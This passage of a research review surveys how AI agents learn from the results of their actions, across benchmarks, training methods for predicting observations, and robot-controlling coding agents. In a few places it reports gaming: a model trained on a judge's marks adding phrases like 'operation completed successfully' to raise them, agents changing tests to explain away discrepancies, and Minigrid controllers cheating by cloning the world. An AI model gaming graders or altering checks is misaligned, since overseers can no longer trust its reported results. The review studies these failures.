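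GPT-6 Astra's scores on hidden games allow the same kind of comparison. With the provider adapter, which uses the same two settings, ARC Prize measured scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, where Astra keeps only the notes it writes, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Evidently Astra could work out the rules of nearly all these games, but it often couldn't write notes good enough to continue from. More thinking on each turn partly made up for that.

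Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with reasoning switched off than at low effort. This may be because the harness carries forward Astra's visible replies but not its reasoning, though this is a guess.

ARC Prize has good reasons for keeping the standard harness. It gives every model the same minimal interface, so a higher score can't come from a company's own memory software. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

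The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people because it preserves Astra's reasoning between moves, and human testers could also remember why they had pressed a key. But outsiders can't read that reasoning, whereas the standard harness leaves notes that anyone can inspect. The standard harness therefore gives better evidence of what Astra believed about a game, although it is a worse test of how well Astra can play.

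### Maps of a codebase

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tests whether agents can build a map of how the files in a software project fit together. The agent explores an unfamiliar Python project of 27 to 30 files with uninformative names such as mod_a.py. It gets 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every three actions, it has to write down its current map, including which files depend on which, how they depend on each other, and what design rules the project follows.

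Sapunov generated the projects with a program, so the correct map is known exactly. Imports make up about two-thirds of the dependencies, and a simple parser can find them. The others are harder. A configuration file may determine which modules the program loads, for example, without any import statement naming them. The main score combines precision P, the share of the agent's stated dependencies that are right, with recall R, the share of real dependencies that it states:

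F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.664. A program that opened files at random and listed their imports scored 0.538, higher than all four Gemini models.

Some of those models lost information they had already written down. Gemini 2.5 Pro built a reasonable map by its ninth action, then left 12 correct dependencies out of its next one. Gemini 3 Flash tended to list only the last three to five files it had looked at. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than 2.5 Pro, never dropped a correct dependency. Sapunov suspects the models that lost information wrote each map from scratch instead of updating the previous one.

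To find out whether the maps helped the agents, Sapunov varied what happened to them:

| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Maps stay in context | 0.676 | 0.469 |
| No map until the end | 0.538 | 0.480 |
| Agent writes maps, harness removes them | 0.464 | 0.401 |

GPT-5.3-Codex apparently used its old maps as working memory. On one project, it opened four more of the relevant files after a more detailed request for a map exposed gaps. Gemini's dependency score didn't benefit, but its score for design rules rose from 0.273 without intermediate maps to 0.516 with them. Sapunov infers that Gemini used the stored maps to reason about the whole project. However, Gemini still scored 0.481 when the harness removed its maps, so most of the benefit may have come from having to think about design rules repeatedly.

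Models didn't reliably do better when given all the files at once than when they explored them, so having the information in context doesn't guarantee that a model will organise it. With all the files, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.457, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.696.

Sapunov calls these results preliminary. They come from three projects with the same basic architecture, one run per model on each, and a single set of prompts. The results also depended heavily on wording, since every model scored zero on design rules until Sapunov added definitions and worked examples. The scoring is strict, so a model gets no credit for a correct dependency in the wrong format, and it may know more than it writes. The agents couldn't run code, so the benchmark measures what they remember from reading. Sapunov has built a test of whether agents revise their maps after the code changes, which would be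 more relevant to Sutton's argument, but hasn't reported results from it.

In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the code does change. An agent builds a small web server from a specification and then receives up to 100 requests, each combining five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. The project can grow to about 6,000 lines. The benchmark tests the whole server after each request, and the run ends at the first request that the agent can't get right. The researchers tested seven open-weight models in six harnesses, because the leading closed models would have cost too much.

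With no retries, the best combination passed an average of 6.2 rounds before its first failure. An agent with a constant 86% chance of passing each round would average the same, so the result doesn't necessarily indicate rapid forgetting. With detailed error messages and two retries per round, the best model, GLM-5, averaged 57 rounds, which corresponds to a success rate of nearly 99% per round. When the only feedback was that some test had failed, it averaged 10.7.

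The logs contain better evidence of forgetting. Agents often accepted empty values in fields where the instructions prohibited them. Sobal and colleagues think the agents paid less attention to the instructions as the context grew. The agents could have reread the instruction file, which stayed in the working directory. Compaction also caused failures. Two models tried to use tools when they were supposed to be writing a summary. OpenCode, the harness, responded with an error that ended 8 of 20 runs for one model and 5 of 20 for the other.

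The gain from detailed feedback shows that agents can use a precise result to correct their code. To show that they also learn from it, an experiment would have to check whether an agent whose code fails a test in round 3 because it accepts an empty value makes the same mistake with a new field in round 30.

### Notes that outlast the session

Files are the most direct reply to Sutton, because an agent can keep them indefinitely and change them whenever a result surprises it. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system built around this idea. While playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro could edit its own instructions, a memory and a library of Python routines, but not its weights. It scored 20.54%, compared with 8.25% for the same model in another harness, Hermes. Saved routines produced 62% of its moves. Hermes also had a memory, but the model hardly ever saved anything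 there and kept rewriting similar scripts.

On the levels it completed, Karten's agent used 1.48 times as many moves as people, while the Hermes agent used 15.3 times as many. The comparison is unfair to Hermes because Karten's harness stopped a game if the agent used more than five times as many moves as people on any level, whereas Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 moves. And reusing a routine, as the recipe agent that always cleared the cache first did, doesn't require a world model.

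Mistakes saved in an agent's permanent notes can persist. Karten's system gives each memory a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), but Karten says misleading evidence is still a problem. Bedi (2026), in *Learning Machines*, reports that software that looks for lessons after every response tends to find some every time. Bedi usually lets the agent decide when to save a lesson.

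The manuals that GPT-5.6 wrote for other models are a more demanding test of written notes, because the reader can't fill in gaps from its own experience of the game. Bedi, whose company Agno makes the memory software involved, did include a control without the manuals. These are the scores on the public games, in percent:

| Condition | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Grok 4.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manuals | 37.33 | 37.40 | 7.92 |
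| Manuals supplied | 96.42 | 89.31 | 83.46 (unfinished) |

Gemini's figure comes from its second run with the manuals. The first scored 88.78%, so scores vary between runs, but not nearly enough to explain the increase from 37.33%. The gain came without any change to a model's weights.

It is less clear whether the manuals taught the rules or gave away the solutions. The extract Bedi published contains mostly rules, such as that a red block reverses gravity and can be used only once, and that a striped block kills only on its striped side. But it also includes a correction to an earlier note about a hazard on level 6, and Bedi mentions that GPT-5.6 had described a particular diagonal path. GPT-5.6 covered that path in 18 clicks and Gemini in 7, so Gemini wasn't just copying moves, but it did have some information about the layout before it started.

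Bedi argues that the manuals can't contain solutions because Gemini still got stuck on level 6 of lf52, the game with the most notes. This only shows that the manuals lacked a usable solution to that level. The public games have the same levels every time, so a manual could help a lot by recording where things are. A better test would give Gemini only the notes that GPT-5.6 made on levels 1 to 3, then start it on level 4. If it still needed far fewer moves than a copy without the notes, it would have to be using the rules, because the notes would contain nothing about the level it was playing.

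## Training agents to predict the results of their actions

Manuals and notes change what a model reads, but developers can also change the model itself by training it on records of agents' actions and the results. This is closer to what Sutton asks for, because the model predicts the result of an action, sees the real result, and is adjusted when the two differ. But this training happens before the agent starts a job, so the agent still has to find out the details of a particular project as it works.

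### What a log can teach

An agent's log records each action with its result, so every step can serve as a prediction exercise without anyone having to label the answer. This invented log comes from the shop with the stale price, and its patch deletes the saved copy of a price whenever the price changes.

```
$ pytest -q test_price.py
1 passed
$ pytest -q
FAILED test_price.py - expected 8, got 10
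1 failed, 41 passed
$ git apply delete_stale_copy.patch
$ pytest -q
42 passed
```

Developers can train a model on this log in three ways. The most common is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same task several times and gets a reward for each success. It minimises

L_RL = −E[ Σₜ Aₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gives to the action it took at step t, given the history. Aₜ, the advantage, is how much better this attempt did than average. In a simple version, if two of eight attempts fix the bug, the average reward is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for the successes and −0.25 for the failures. If the attempt above is one of the successes, training makes all four commands more likely in similar situations, and the opening run of the price test gets as much credit as the patch. The model reads the commands' outputs, but this training never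 requires it to predict them.

The second way is to train the model to predict the next observation:

L_WM = −E[ log π(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) ]

Now only the outputs count toward the loss. A model that gave the failure in the full suite a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3 (−ln 0.1), and one that gave it a 90% chance has a loss of 0.1. The loss doesn't depend on whether running the suite was a sensible choice or whether the agent ever fixed the bug.

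The third way adds the two together:

L = L_RL + λ L_WM

where λ sets how much prediction counts. The model gets credit both for commands that led to a repair and for expecting what they would print. Since the same weights do both jobs, what the model learns from predicting outputs may improve its choice of commands, but nothing in the formula guarantees it.

### Prediction as a separate stage

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta trained partly on records of running code. In the records from the Python interpreter, each action is a line of code and the state includes the values of the program's variables. For example, the record of a loop that adds 3 and 4 might show a total going from 0 to 3 to 7. Other records came from agents working in containers, which are isolated copies of a computer system. Meta then trained the model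 with reinforcement learning on coding, maths and software engineering tasks.

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this last stage did not reward or check the model's predictions. A good coding score for the finished model therefore wouldn't show how much the execution records had helped, particularly as general-purpose models can also predict the output of short programs. A comparison with an otherwise identical model, trained on the same amount of ordinary code instead of the records, would show how much they had helped.

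*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies next-observation prediction to agents more broadly. It starts the agent from points in expert demonstrations, so the agent can explore late stages of a task that it would seldom reach by itself. The agent then trains on the results of its actions, without needing a reward. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reproduced this training step without an expert. Its model attempted each task four times and trained on three action–observation pairs from the best attempt. This gives the model very little prediction practice per task and leaves out failed attempts, which may contain the more surprising outcomes.

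The largest project of this kind is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), published in June. Alibaba's Qwen Team collected more than 10 million records from seven kinds of environment: terminals, software projects, web search, external tools, Android phones, browsers and desktop computers. The team trained models first to continue the records and then to reason explicitly about the next observation. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions.

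Many tool responses mostly repeat the request, and a model learns little from predicting them. The Qwen Team therefore counted how many words in each response were new. In the first stage, only 5% of the text in these repetitive responses counted toward the loss, though the model could still read all of it.

The team tested the models on 2,170 predictions. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the environment's real response and scored it out of 100. The training raised the smaller model's average from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. In a separate experiment, the team used only terminal records for the reinforcement learning stage. Scores rose from 32.8 to 47.0 for terminals and from 52.0 to 63.5 for software projects.

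The Qwen Team takes this transfer as a sign that the model learned how environments respond in general. But the improvement on other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems too soon for the model to have learned much about software. It had no earlier training as a simulator, so it may have been learning to act as one using knowledge it already had.

Training on a judge's marks also rewarded cheating. The model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predicted outputs because they raised its marks. The team countered this partly by checking some predictions with programs that such phrases can't influence.

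A good predictor can help train an agent without being part of it. The Qwen Team used its larger model to simulate 4,000 workspaces for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and trained a separate agent in them. The agent's score on the benchmark Claw-Eval rose from 65.4 to 69.7, compared with 66.7 when a general-purpose Qwen model was the simulator. *SWE-World* (2026) similarly replaces real test runs with predicted ones for bug-fixing agents, because runnable copies of old repositories take a lot of resources to build. In both cases, the world model is in the simulator, and the agent may or may not learn one of its own by training there.

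The Qwen Team also trained a single model first to predict and then to act, which improved its results on seven agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. This is more direct evidence about whether prediction helps an agent choose actions, but the improvement may also come from the extra training itself.

### Learning to act and predict together

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaW, a method that trains the model to predict observations during reinforcement learning instead of in a separate stage. The observations come from the attempts that reinforcement learning already produces, and training on them adds about 2% to the training time.

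Lu and colleagues found that training a model to predict the results of its actions with the logarithmic loss can backfire. A web page may contain an order number that nobody could predict, and the logarithmic loss pushes the model hard to learn it anyway. If the model gives a piece of text probability p, the strength of that push is 1 − p. They replaced the logarithm with a loss of 1 − p, which changes the strength of the push to p(1 − p). For text with a probability of 1%, the new push is a hundredth as strong. They also stop training on any text once its probability exceeds 20%. The drawback is that the new loss also weakens the push to learn a real rule when the model gives its results a very low probability, so the model will be slow to learn such a rule.

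PaW also sets λ for each task to one minus the average reward divided by the maximum reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, λ is 0.75, and if all eight succeed, it is zero. Prediction therefore matters most on tasks the agent can't yet do.

Lu and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding prediction raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. With the ordinary logarithmic loss, the same model scored 68.5% and 57.2%, worse than without prediction.

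The agent doesn't write down predictions while it works, so its improvement must come from a change in how its weights turn a history into an action, not from thinking longer before each move. However, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the tasks involved software.

### When the output doesn't show what changed

Yu (2026) argues in *Predict the Product, Not the Observation* that the next observation is a poor prediction target for coding agents, because an edit gets the same confirmation whether or not it fixes the bug. In the shop's log, for example, the patch prints nothing, and it would also print nothing if it had made the bug worse. A model can therefore predict this output perfectly even if it can't predict whether the patch works.

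One reply is that the effects of a silent change usually show up later. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that silently deletes report.txt. A later command to display the file should produce an error, which a model can predict only if it has kept track of the deletion. Similarly, predicting "42 passed" at the end of the shop's log requires some idea of what the patch did. Training on whole logs can therefore teach a model about silent changes, but only those that the agent later checks.

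Yu's second point, that the agent's own tests can disagree with the official ones it doesn't see, is harder to answer. Suppose the patch had emptied the shop's cache before every lookup, and a hidden test checked that a second lookup comes from the cache. The visible suite might still print "42 passed", and a model that predicted this would be right about the output but wrong about whether the patch worked.

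Agents often misjudge how well their work will score. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, models read the logs of their own runs and forecast their scores on hidden cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points for the best calibrated and 40 for the worst, even though the models were told in the prompt how the hidden cases differed from those available during development.

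Agents fail partly because their own checks are flawed. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 runs in which agents completed an engineering calculation but failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of them, the agent's reference calculation shared an unchecked assumption or a mistake with the code it was meant to check. In 30, the agent changed the test, or its interpretation of the result, to explain away a discrepancy. More practice at predicting the results of such checks wouldn't help an agent notice that the checks were flawed.

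### Forecasting whether the repair works

Yu addresses this with PreVision, which trains the agent to forecast the state of the software it is building. The prediction target changes from p(o′ | h, a) to something like p(y | h, a), where y is whether the code will pass the official tests or how the finished program will behave. During training, PreVision inserts verified forecasts into the agent's reasoning at important decision points, and the agent learns to produce such forecasts itself and act on them.

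On SWE-MM, a collection of repository tasks, an agent trained with PreVision had a success rate 10.4 percentage points higher than one trained only to act. The gain was 7.7 points on another collection, which combines SWE-rebench V2 and ScaleSWE. The agent's predictions also improved.

A correct forecast of failure would probably be useful. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents learned from an outside check that their work had failed, but not why. They then repaired between a third and a half of their failures in one round. Restarting them from the same state without this information didn't help. Evidently, the agents could have fixed many of these mistakes but didn't know they had made them.

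However, a forecast of whether a patch will pass the official tests is narrow. It is what reinforcement learning calls a value function, an estimate of how likely an action is to lead to success, and it depends on the goal. If the shop's owner decided that prices should update only at midnight, a forecast trained on the old tests would be misleading, but knowledge of how the cache works would still be correct. Forecasts of how the program will behave are much closer to a world model in this respect. Training a separate agent on each kind of forecast would show which kind produces the gain.

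ANTE, the system that Ge and colleagues developed, stays closer to what the agent can observe. Before every action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and forecasts whether a check will pass and whether the command will run cleanly. It also says whether it trusts the forecast. The harness then runs the command and scores the answer. A trusted forecast earns α if it is right and loses γ if it is wrong, with

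γ = α q* / (1 − q*)

where q* is a target accuracy. If q* is 75% and α is 1, γ is 3. An agent that is right with probability p can then expect p − 3(1 − p) from trusting its forecast, which is positive only if p is above 75%. Declining to trust a forecast also has a small cost, so the agent can't escape every penalty by never committing itself.

This training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 25.0% to 57.2%. A matched agent trained without the forecasts, using a standard method called GRPO, scored 6.2 points lower, or about 51%. Roughly four-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the forecasts.

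The accuracy of ANTE's forecasts rose from 44% to 69% during training, but the forecasts probably also became easier. The agent chooses which checks to run, and more of them presumably pass as it gets better at fixing bugs, so "pass" becomes a safer guess. Testing the agent on a fixed set of actions from other agents' logs would measure its predictions more fairly.

### Choosing which parts of the output to predict

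*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the observation as the target, unlike PreVision, but discards most of it. Like Lu, Ran and colleagues object that some of the text is unpredictable, and they add that even predictable text may be irrelevant to the task.

The method splits an observation into units, such as sentences in a search result or product listings on a web page. It then scores each unit c by how likely the agent's actual next response u would have been if the agent had seen only that unit:

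s = log π(u | h, a, c) / |u|

where |u| is the length of the response. The model trains only on units that score at least half a standard deviation above the average for that observation. It also trains less on units it can already predict.

The table compares three ways of training two Qwen models. The middle column shows ECHO, an earlier method that predicts the whole observation. The figures are percentages of correct answers or successful purchases.

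| Model and task | Task reward only | Plus whole observation | Plus selected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, simple questions | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| 1.7B, multi-step questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| 1.7B, shopping | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| 8B, simple questions | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| 8B, multi-step questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| 8B, shopping | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

Training the models to predict everything helped the larger one in every case but made the smaller one slightly worse at answering questions. Training them to predict only selected parts helped in all six cases. When Ran and colleagues removed the selection but kept the rest of the method, the smaller model's score on multi-step questions fell from 22.1% to 20.3%, so choosing which text to predict accounts for some of the gain.

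The method selects sentences based on what the agent did next, which may have been a mistake. If the agent misread a search result and pursued a false lead, the method will favour the sentence that misled the agent. Ran and colleagues note that their score measures correlation, and that changing parts of the observation to see what happens would better test which parts matter.

Selection also can't solve Yu's problem. It can remove a timestamp from a long test log, but a silent patch produces no text to select from. PreVision avoids this by using the verified outcome, which comes from outside the log. That outcome is easy enough to obtain for a public repository with official tests, but much harder for a team with no tests beyond the agent's own.

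### Better models of the world, or just more training?

If training an agent to predict the results of its actions also makes it act better, the natural explanation is that the agent uses what it learned about its environment. The main alternative is that any additional supervision might have helped. Reinforcement learning often gives an agent only a single reward after dozens of actions, and nothing to learn from if every attempt fails, while prediction gives it something to learn from at every step.

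Lu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop. With task rewards alone, its success rate was only 4.0%, because it hardly ever earned a reward. When it was also trained to predict the results of its actions, its success rate reached 62.2%. The prediction training may have taught the model how WebShop works, or it may just have changed the model enough to reach its first few successes by chance, after which it could learn from the rewards.

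To distinguish between these explanations, Lu and colleagues ran two controls with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one, they shuffled the observations, so the model trained on real text from the environment paired with the wrong actions. In the other, they used random text.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Plus correct observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
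| Plus shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Plus random text | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Shuffled observations produced 2.2 of the 7.9 points gained on ALFWorld and 0.6 of the 8.0 on WebShop, so most of the benefit depended on matching actions with their real consequences. This is the best evidence among these studies that agents use what they learn from prediction. However, Lu and colleagues report no such control for the large gain with Llama. Shuffled text might also do some harm, which would hide a benefit from extra supervision.

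A further control would hide the action and have the model predict the observation from the history alone. The model would still learn what usually comes next, but not how its own action affects it. If it improved just as much, the gain wouldn't require a world model in the sense of p(o′ | h, a).

PreVision and ANTE need more controls because their agents write forecasts while they work. Writing anything before acting lets a model do more computation first, so one comparison agent should write text of the same length that isn't a forecast. Verifying PreVision's forecasts during training also reveals, partway through a task, how the code will perform. Another comparison agent should receive those same results as intermediate rewards, without predicting them. If PreVision still did better than both, practice in forecasting would be the likely reason.

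Researchers can also test whether an agent relies on its forecasts by changing them. For example, they can change "pass" to "fail" in an agent's forecast for a patch and see whether it reconsiders, much as Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. ANTE explicitly makes the agent's actions depend on its forecasts. When the agent forecasts a failure or doesn't trust its forecast, ANTE can have it propose several other actions and carry out the one with the best forecast. Any improvement must come from the forecasts or from having more actions to choose from, and comparing this method with picking a proposal at random would show which.

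The gains also suggest that the agents either lacked some of this knowledge beforehand or had it but didn't use it. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a way to look for knowledge that an agent may not be using. The paper trains probes on the internal activations of two ordinary coding agents to predict properties of the program the agent is working on, both at that moment and up to 50 steps later. If a probe beats chance at predicting the result of an edit that the agent hasn't yet written, the activations contain some information about that result, although the probe's success might come partly from recognising easy tasks. If ordinary agents do have such information, part of what PreVision teaches could be the habit of using it.

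It is unclear how much of this applies to the leading agents. PaW's gain on WebShop shrank from 8.0 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4.0 with 7 billion and 2.4 with 14 billion, perhaps because larger models already know more about the consequences of their actions. But Ran's method improved question answering more for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one. ANTE also scored 57.2% on SWE-bench Verified, far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.4% in Belcak's experiment, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained Sol to predict the results of its actions.

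## Experiments in the physical world

Software is unusually easy to experiment on. Running a program takes few resources, an agent can restore an earlier version and try again, the same input usually gives the same result, and a failure often produces an error message that names a line of code. Experiments in the physical world have none of these advantages. Researchers have recently put coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in charge of robots, mostly in simulation, and the results show how well agents learn without these advantages.

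Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) review this research in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. They write that a repository usually comes with tests that define success, but in a robot task somebody has to decide, for example, how steady a coffee pot on a stove needs to be. They think trustworthy evidence about what robot programs do is still hard to get, even as the programs become easy to write.

### From a log to a diagnosis

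Their running example is a kitchen robot that has to put a moka pot, a small coffee maker with a handle, on a stove. The agent's program finds the pot in a camera image, chooses where to grip it, moves the gripper there, closes it and lifts. The pot stays on the table. An invented log of the attempt might look like this:

```
find_object("moka pot")    ok, outline covers the whole pot
choose_target(outline)     ok, centre of outline
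move_gripper(target)       ok, stopped 1 mm from target
close_gripper()            ok, fingers fully closed, force 0 N
lift(0.20 m)               ok
check_height("moka pot")   FAILED, pot rose 0.00 m
```

There are at least four possible explanations. The program may have mistaken something else for the pot, aimed at the wrong part of it, missed the point it was aiming at, or let the pot slip. The outline is correct, the gripper stopped where it should have, and the fingers met no resistance, so nothing slipped. The remaining explanation is that the program aimed at the wrong part of the pot, and pictures from before and after the grasp show the fingers closing on air beside the handle. The agent changes the target from the centre of the pot's outline to the handle, tries again from fifty starting positions, and lifts the pot from most of them.

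With only the last line of the log, the agent couldn't have ruled out any of the four explanations. If they were equally likely, it would have had 2 bits of uncertainty, and a rerun that reports only success or failure can remove at most 1. The full log removed both bits without another run. *CaPtain* (2026) builds this kind of feedback into a robot's controls: every command returns a short text with measured positions, contact forces or the reason a motion stopped.

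### What a better log is worth

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) tested a system of this kind on LIBERO-PRO, a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm in which objects have been swapped around or the instructions changed. ASPIRE's execution engine records the inputs and outputs of every perception, planning and control command, along with pictures from just before and after, and reruns the program after each repair. With Claude Opus 4.6, average success was 14% without the engine and 62% with it. Adding an evolutionary search, which writes several programs at a time and builds on the best, raised it to 72%. The agent debugged each program on 15 versions of a scene and the researchers scored it on 50 others, so replaying a lucky sequence of movements wouldn't have been enough.

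Lu and colleagues credit the rise from 14% to 62% to the engine, while Li and colleagues credit it to the engine together with ASPIRE's library of saved skills. In either case, the agent gained better logs and the chance to test its repairs. Testing an agent that could rerun its programs just as often but saw only "success" or "failure" would show how much the logs contributed.

In one of ASPIRE's own cases, an agent used a log much as in the moka pot example. A household robot could see a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to approach it. The log showed that the robot had found the radio but the route planner kept returning an error. The agent worked out that its destinations were within about 20 cm of the table's edge, where the planner rejected them to avoid a collision. It wrote a routine that tries other directions and saved it in the library, with a note on the cause and when the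 routine applies. The note gives the agent more than the recipe agent had when it learned to clear the shop's cache, because it includes a reason that also applies to other furniture.

Such notes also helped with new tasks. Lu and colleagues had ASPIRE build a library of notes from 90 short tasks, then write programs for longer ones without debugging. It succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier robot-coding agent. The two systems differ in other ways, but ASPIRE's success rate also rose as the library grew, which is better evidence that the notes contained general knowledge.

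Newer models need less help from the search. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached 96% to 99% on the three main groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks through debugging alone, and the search added at most two points. The comparison without the engine used Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much the newer models depend on detailed logs.

### Seeing what went wrong

A robot's most important evidence is often visual, and the agent has to interpret it. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of feedback on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Most models did better when they could read their program's printed output and error messages and try again. Adding the raw camera image after each attempt made them do worse than with the text alone. The best results came from adding a separate vision model's written description of what had changed since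 the last image.

Fu and colleagues suspect that training rarely gives models practice in reasoning about code and pictures of a physical task together. A description can also help with diagnosis by picking out the relevant detail. The picture of the failed grasp shows the handle, the stove and the pattern on the tablecloth, whereas "the fingers closed to the left of the handle" contains little except the useful fact. But the vision model also knew the task and reported whether the agent had completed it, so some of the benefit may have come from this extra judgment of success. And if the description had left out which side of the handle the fingers were on, the agent could not have learned this from the text.

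Agents without pictures partly compensated by taking measurements. For example, they added commands to print the estimated positions of objects, and compared the heights of two cubes to check that one was on top of the other.

The finding about raw images may be out of date, because the newest model in the comparison was GPT-5.2. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tests when it acted directly on camera images, but only 25% of the time on the easier one when it chose ready-made movements based on text descriptions. The available movements also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of images with text, but images evidently don't prevent Astra from acting well.

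A coding agent can still misread the results of its actions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large study in simulation and on eight real robot setups, describes a task in which Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. Astra saw a handle overlapping a peg in the camera image and took this as proof that the mug was hanging there. However, a peg behind the handle looks the same from that angle as a peg through it, and the mug ended up on the table.

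In another task, Astra had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower showed only the stem. Astra moved the robot's free arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. Nobody had shown it how to do this. Moving the free arm was an experiment in the sense that its only value was the information it provided.

### Reading the rules or trying things out

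A program can also simulate a small world, which allows a more controlled comparison between reading and experimenting. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (Boulet, Hinaut and Moulin-Frier, 2025) tested Mini-SWE-agent, running GPT-5-mini, on 20 tasks from Minigrid, where a character moves around a grid, picks up keys, opens doors and avoids lava. The agent had to write a program that controls the character.

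The researchers varied whether the agent could read Minigrid's source code and whether it could write scripts to probe how the world behaves. In every condition, the agent could submit a finished controller and see how often the controller succeeded. They ran each task 30 times per condition and estimated the best success rate among five attempts.

| Agent's access | Whole map visible | Only the character's view visible |
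|---|---|---|
| Source code and probing | Solved all but one task | Many tasks unsolved |
| Probing only | About as good as both | No clear difference |
| Source code only | Little better than neither | No clear difference |
| Neither | Much worse, but solved some tasks | No clear difference |

This result is almost the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found when they banned coding agents from running tests during repairs. Reading Minigrid's source code helped little, even though it contains all of the rules. But GPT-5-mini is a fairly weak model, and a model that predicts what programs do as well as GPT-5.6 Sol might get much more from the code. The scripts also let the agent debug its own controller, so the gain from probing may not mean that it learned the rules of the world. Asking the agent to predict the effects of unfamiliar actions before and after probing would show whether it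 did.

Some early controllers cheated. One created copies of the world from different random seeds until a copy matched its observations, then planned its route inside that copy, so it had a perfect world model without having learned one. Before the researchers added safeguards, most successes on the hardest tasks came from cheating.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Embodied First Exam*, with a current model and much harder worlds. They gave Astra 391 tasks on simulated robots. At first, Astra had only the robot's sensors and could not restart most tasks. They then gave it the exact state of every object, unlimited resets with saved states, or both.

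| What Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and exact state | 45% |
| Sensors and resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Resets helped more than exact state information, most clearly at stages that need precision, such as fitting parts together. Of 91 failures at such stages, a second attempt solved 19% with neither aid, 21% with exact state and 36% with resets. Exact positions give the agent the current state, s, but fitting parts together also depends on p(s′ | s, a), which describes how the parts will move when they touch. Claude Opus 5.5 had this kind of trouble when trying to assemble a fan in the sensor-only setting. It held the front guard more than 30 degrees out of line and kept pushing, which moved the whole fan.

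Resets may have let Astra learn how the parts behave, or they may just have given it more chances. If two further attempts each had a 19% chance of success, at least one would succeed 34% of the time (1 − 0.81²), which is close to 36%. This is a rough estimate because the real chances vary between tasks, but luck could explain much of the gain. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which luck helps less. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is scored on ten new scenes. Comparing it with a copy that had no notes would show what it learned from practice.

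### When attempts are slow, noisy and permanent

On a real robot, even a correct repair is hard to confirm. Suppose the old moka pot program lifts the pot 30% of the time and, before testing, the agent considers it equally likely that the new version succeeds 90% of the time or is no better than the old one. One successful lift makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of an improvement, and three in a row make them 27 to 1. In a deterministic game like those in ARC-AGI-3, the agent would need only one trial. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot in the Astra study, a single manipulation trial took over an hour, most of which Astra spent thinking.

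The agent also has to know whether the lift succeeded. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. If such a judge is right 77% of the time in both cases, and one attempt in five succeeds, only 46% of the attempts it marks as successful are real successes, so an agent that kept every program the judge approved would keep more bad programs than good ones.

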